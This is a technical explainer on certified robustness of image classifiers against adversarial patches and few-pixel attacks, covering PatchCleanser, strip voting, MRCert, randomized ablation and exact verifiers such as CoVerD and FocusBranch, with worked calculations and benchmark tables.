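Proofs are possible because the attacker has to leave most of the image unchanged. If the defender covers the region containing the patch, only clean pixels remain. But the defender doesn't know where the patch is.

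### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser, as Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) describe it in *PatchCleanser*, tries a set of square masks that together cover every possible patch position. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks along each axis, the distance s between neighbouring masks and the mask width m are

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉

m = p + s − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. A 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six masks per axis give s = ⌈193/6⌉ = 33 and m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. Along each axis, the masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 masks in all. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63 and just fits under the first mask. A patch that starts at pixel 33 fits under the second. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides it completely.

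PatchCleanser then classifies the image in two rounds:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks separately and classify the 36 results. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, find the majority answer. For each mask that led to a different answer, keep that mask in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second one, and classify the results. If all 36 agree with the answer from the first mask alone, return that answer.
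3. If no such answer passes this test, return the majority answer from the first round.

Suppose an attacker puts a toaster patch on a photograph of a cat. In the first round, 34 masks leave enough of the patch visible for the network to answer "toaster". One mask covers half of the patch, and the network answers "lamp". Another covers all of it, and the network answers "cat". PatchCleanser checks "lamp" by keeping its mask in place and adding each of 36 second masks in turn. One of these covers the rest of the patch and changes the answer to "cat", so PatchCleanser rejects "lamp". The "cat" mask already covers the whole patch, so the answer stays "cat" with every second mask, and PatchCleanser returns it.

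### Why the answer is guaranteed

The guarantee holds for any photograph that the network classifies correctly under every pair of masks before the attack, including pairs in which both masks are the same. After the attacker adds a patch, PatchCleanser can return an answer in only three ways:

- **All first-round answers agree.** One of them comes from a mask that hides the patch. The network then sees the same pixels as in the masked original, so this answer is correct, and so are the others.
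- **A minority answer passes the second round.** One of the second masks hides the patch, so at least one of the 36 second-round answers is correct. Since all 36 agree, the returned answer is correct.
- **PatchCleanser falls back on the majority.** If the majority were wrong, the correct answer from the mask that hides the patch would be a minority answer. It would have passed the second round, because every pair containing that mask leads to the correct answer. PatchCleanser would then have returned an answer in the second round, so the majority must be right.

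This argument makes no assumption about the patch's content or about how the attacker found it, so full knowledge of the defence doesn't help.

To certify a test image, the defender checks every pair of masks on the unaltered image. There are 36 × 35/2 = 630 pairs of different masks and 36 pairs of identical ones, which makes 666 predictions. In everyday use, an unattacked image usually needs only the 36 predictions of the first round.

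The check requires the true label, so it works on a labelled test set but not on a new image from a camera. A certified accuracy of 62.1% therefore describes how the defence performs on images like those in the test set, but a user can't tell from it whether a particular answer is safe.

### How much accuracy and time it costs

Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with a vision transformer that had 84.8% accuracy on ImageNet without a defence:

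| Area of the square patch | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |

For a 2% patch, PatchCleanser classifies about 22% of the photographs correctly when there is no attack but can't prove that they are robust. This is the difference between the two columns. Some of these photographs may still be safe against every such patch, because the check fails if even one pair of masks leads to a wrong answer, and two 64-pixel masks can hide 16% of the picture, including the object itself.

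With 36 masks, PatchCleanser took about 0.67 seconds per image. Using fewer masks saves time, but each mask has to be larger. With two masks per axis, for example, each mask would be 128 pixels wide and hide a third of the picture. In Xiang and colleagues' fastest setting, the time fell to 0.08 seconds and certified accuracy to 44.3%, while accuracy without an attack was still 82.7%. Even at that speed, one processor could not check every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video. The researchers suggest checking only some frames or spreading the masks over several processors.

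The proof also depends on an assumed patch size. A sticker fills more pixels as the camera gets closer, and masks designed for a 32-pixel patch guarantee nothing against one 64 pixels wide. The defender can design masks for the larger size, but certified accuracy then falls to 46.1%, and to 20.5% for a patch half as wide as the image.

Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. In a test on 500 photographs, it was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the image, but 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of up to that area. Against two separate 1% squares it was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% against one 2% square. To handle two patches, PatchCleanser has to mask two places at a time, and the certificate requires correct predictions with any four masks in place.

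### Strip voting and small receptive fields

Other defences leave the patch in the picture but limit how many votes it can influence. Levine and Feizi proposed voting over image strips in 2020. The classifier sees one narrow vertical strip, b pixels wide, at a time and votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. If one strip starts at every pixel column and strips wrap around from the right edge to the left, a patch p pixels wide touches at most p + b − 1 strips.

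With 224 strips of width 19, a 32-pixel patch touches at most 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 strips. In the worst case, all 50 votes move from the winner to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 100 votes is safe. If "cat" leads "dog" by 150 votes to 40, the attacker can at most reduce this to 100 to 90, and "cat" still wins. A lead of 130 to 60 could become 80 to 110, and "dog" would win.

This method is limited because a narrow strip often shows too little of an object to recognise it. In 2022, Salman and colleagues improved the results considerably by using a vision transformer to classify the strips.

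*PatchGuard* instead limits the patch's influence inside the network by using features with small receptive fields. Suppose each feature covers 17×17 pixels and neighbouring features start 8 pixels apart. A 32-pixel patch then touches at most (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 features per axis, or 36 of the 676 features in a 224×224 image. To keep a few extreme values from determining the result, *PatchGuard* removes the window with the most evidence for a class before adding up the rest. This is fast because the network runs only once, but features that cover only a small area are less effective for recognising objects.

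Chiang and colleagues broke two early patch filters with adaptive attacks and published the first certified patch defence. It calculated guaranteed limits on every value in the network, but training took so much computation that the defence worked only for small networks and small images.

### Certified accuracy since PatchCleanser

*PatchCURE* (2023) combines small receptive fields with masking to balance accuracy, robustness and speed. The early layers have small receptive fields, so a patch affects only part of their output. A secure operation such as double masking then processes that output with the later layers, which can combine information from the whole image. The defender can choose where to split the network between these two stages.

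The table compares the defences on ImageNet against a patch covering about 2% of the image. The PatchCURE and Salman figures come from *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Xiang and colleagues.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip voting, Levine and Feizi | 44.4% | 14.0% | 4.74 |
| Strip voting, Salman and colleagues | 69.3% | 38.3% | – |
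| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 0.04 |
| PatchCleanser, fastest setting | 82.7% | 44.3% | 0.08 |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 0.67 |
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | – |

PatchCleanser's 2021 figure is still the highest in the table, but later work may have surpassed it. Saha and colleagues developed better training for the classifier, and *CertMask* (2025) addresses the choice of masks. The table also shows PatchCURE at only one of its possible settings.

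### Detecting a patch instead of recovering the label

PatchCleanser certifies recovery, meaning that it returns the correct label despite the patch. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that the defence will either return the correct label or raise an alarm. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, provides certified detection.

Detection needs only one round of masks. Suppose the network classifies the unaltered photograph correctly under each of the 36 masks. If a patch changes the network's answer to "toaster", the mask that hides the patch still leads to "cat", and the disagreement raises the alarm. The certificate requires 36 correct predictions instead of 666, so more images qualify. In Xiang and colleagues' tests with a 2% patch, Minority Reports reached up to 74.3% certified accuracy, but reaching that figure lowered its accuracy on unattacked images, where a disagreement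 between masks causes a false alarm. When both defences had about 84% accuracy without an attack, each certified about 60% of the photographs.

An attacker who can't fool a detector may still be able to set off its alarm on every image. This may be acceptable for a website that can send suspicious uploads to a person for review, but a driverless car can't do that while driving.

Detection certificates usually require the network to classify the unaltered image correctly and to give the same answer under every mask. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, which can also certify many images that do not meet these conditions.

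### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

A user who receives an image would like to know whether the answer for that image is safe. PatchCleanser's check can be adapted to compare all the masked predictions with the network's own answer instead of the true label. But this check always fails when a patch has fooled the network on an otherwise certifiable image. For example, the network answers "toaster" on the full image but "cat" when a mask hides the patch. PatchCleanser still recovers "cat", but it can't certify that this label is right.

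MRCert solves this problem by testing more masks. If the image fails the two-mask check, MRCert searches for a single mask after which adding any two more masks doesn't change the answer. It returns that answer, and certifies it if adding any three more masks doesn't change it either.

The certificate guarantees the same answer for every image that differs from the input in one patch-sized region. If the input contains a patch, the unaltered original is one of those images, so both must receive the same answer. Other images among them have the attacker's patch and a second one elsewhere, which is why MRCert needs the additional masks.

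The table shows results on unaltered ImageNet photographs. "Certified after any patch" is the share of photographs for which the defence would still return the correct label and a certificate, whatever single patch an attacker added. VOT is a voting defence that Zhou and colleagues extended to give this kind of certificate.

| Defence | Patch width | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Certified after any patch |
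|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT | 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| VOT | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues also attacked 500 photographs. When a 16-pixel patch fooled the unprotected network, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate in 35.1% of cases and PatchCURE in none. But across all 500 photographs, PatchCURE returned the correct label more often, 67.6% of the time compared with 62.4% for MRCert. With 32-pixel patches, the figures were 62.2% for PatchCURE and 49.0% for MRCert. MRCert's extra caution is a disadvantage for a user who only wants the best guess.

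An MRCert certificate guarantees that the model gives the same answer as it would for the unaltered image, but that answer may be wrong. The guarantee assumes that the input contains at most one patch of the planned size. Certifying the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one consumer graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per photograph. Zhou and colleagues report 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser.

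### Voting with random pixels

Masks and strips don't help against scattered pixels, because no small region contains all the changes. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, instead make many copies of the image, each showing only a small random selection of its pixels. A network classifies each copy, and the results are put to a vote. If the attacker changed only a few pixels, most copies show none of the changed pixels.

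For a CIFAR-10 image with 1,024 pixels, suppose each copy keeps 75. A particular pixel then appears in 75/1,024 = 7.3% of all possible copies. If the attacker changes ρ pixels, the share of copies that contain at least one of them is

Δ = 1 − C(1,024 − ρ, 75)/C(1,024, 75)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

All other copies are identical before and after the attack, so their votes can't change. In the worst case, every affected copy switches from the winning class to the same rival. If the winner's share before the attack is v, it is still at least v − Δ afterwards. No rival can overtake a class that has more than half of the votes, so the answer is safe if

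v > 50% + Δ

| Changed pixels | Copies affected (Δ) | Vote share that guarantees the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 57.3% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| 7 | 41.4% | 91.4% |
| 9 | 49.7% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 53.4% | impossible |

If the network classifies 75% of the copies as "cat", for example, no change to three pixels can alter the result. With 75 pixels kept, this method can't certify robustness to more than nine changed pixels, however good the network is.

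There are far too many possible copies to test them all, so Levine and Feizi use 1,000 random ones to find the leading class and 10,000 others to estimate its share of the vote. The estimate can be slightly off, so they certify an image only if they are 95% confident that the true share is high enough. For one changed pixel, just over 58% of the sampled copies have to vote for the leading class. Unlike PatchCleanser's certificate, this one has a small chance of being wrong.

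On CIFAR-10, the results depended on how many pixels each copy kept. The last column shows the number of changed pixels for which at least half of all test images had a certificate.

| Pixels kept | Accuracy without attack | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.4% | 6 pixels |
| 50 | 74.2% | 7 pixels |
| 75 | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| 100 | 80.9% | 6 pixels |
| 150 | 85.2% | 4 pixels |

Keeping more pixels makes the picture easier to recognise, but each changed pixel then appears in more copies. The version that keeps 75 pixels is about 15 percentage points less accurate than the unprotected network, which had 93.0% accuracy. However, at least half of the images are provably safe against seven changed pixels, whereas attacks that change five pixels fool a normally trained network on about 94% of images.

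On ImageNet, the best setting kept 1,000 of 50,176 pixels. The median certificate covered changes to 16 pixels, and accuracy fell from about 76% to 61%. Each prediction also takes thousands of runs of the network, so the method requires much more computation than PatchCleanser.

The true robustness may be considerably higher than the certificate. On MNIST, the median certificate was 8 pixels, but a black-box attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed. The attack predates the best current random searches, so a stronger one might need fewer pixels. Apart from sampling error, since the test covered only 275 images, we can be certain only that the true median lies between 8 and 31 pixels.

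### Checking every set of pixels

Exact verification takes an ordinary network as it is and tries to prove that it gives the same answer for every possible change to k pixels. An MNIST digit has about 1.6×10¹⁰ sets of four pixels and 2.4×10¹² sets of five, so checking them one by one is impractical.

Calzone, a program from 2023, checks larger groups of pixels instead. If no change to a group of 30 pixels can alter the answer, the same is true of every set of four pixels within the group. Calzone therefore needs a collection of groups that contains every possible set, which mathematicians call a covering design. For seven pixels, labelled A to G, and attacks on two of them, these seven groups of three are enough:

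ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG, CEF

Each of the 21 possible pairs appears in one of them.

For each group, a fast verifier calculates a guaranteed lower limit on the margin when all the group's pixels can take any value. If the limit is positive, the group is safe. If not, the limit may just be too low, so Calzone splits the group into smaller ones and tries again. When a group has only k pixels, Calzone uses a slower, exact solver that finds either a proof or a successful attack.

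Calzone handled up to five changed pixels, but with five it often failed to finish within five hours. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoVerD, which uses better collections of groups. In one four-pixel proof for an MNIST digit, CoVerD started with 292,561 groups of about 34 pixels each. Including the smaller groups it created along the way, it made 659,326 checks in about 23 minutes on eight graphics processors. On average, CoVerD proved robustness to five changed pixels 5.1 times as fast as Calzone, and it completed some six-pixel proofs within 42 minutes.

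Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, tighten the fast verifier's limits by accounting for how many pixels in a group can change at once. This made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added another way to divide the problem. Its program can specify just one of the five changed pixels and try to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same whichever other four change. For an MNIST digit, 784 such proofs, one for each pixel, would cover every five-pixel change. If a proof fails, the program specifies a second pixel and continues from there. It estimates from a sample of cases whether this method or the covering design will be faster.

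Deng and colleagues compared the programs on 11 small networks with 100 images each, mostly MNIST digits, and allowed 30 minutes per image. They first removed images that a network misclassified or for which they already knew a successful five-pixel attack, which left 740 cases. FocusBranch proved 641 of these safe, compared with 375 for the improved CoVerD and 100 for the original. Against six-pixel attacks, FocusBranch proved 367 of 646 cases safe.

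For these networks, 58% of the 1,100 original cases are provably safe against five changed pixels, 33% are misclassified or have a known attack, and only 9% remain undecided.

But the method works only on small networks. Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks with between 384 and 34,688 neurons, while a ResNet-50 computes millions of values for each photograph. For CIFAR-10, they tried only three changed pixels and ten images, and proved robustness in four of the five cases that remained after removing errors and known attacks. Larger images also have many more sets of pixels to cover. A 224×224 photograph has about 2×10¹³ sets of three pixels, compared with about 1.8×10⁸ for a CIFAR-10 image.
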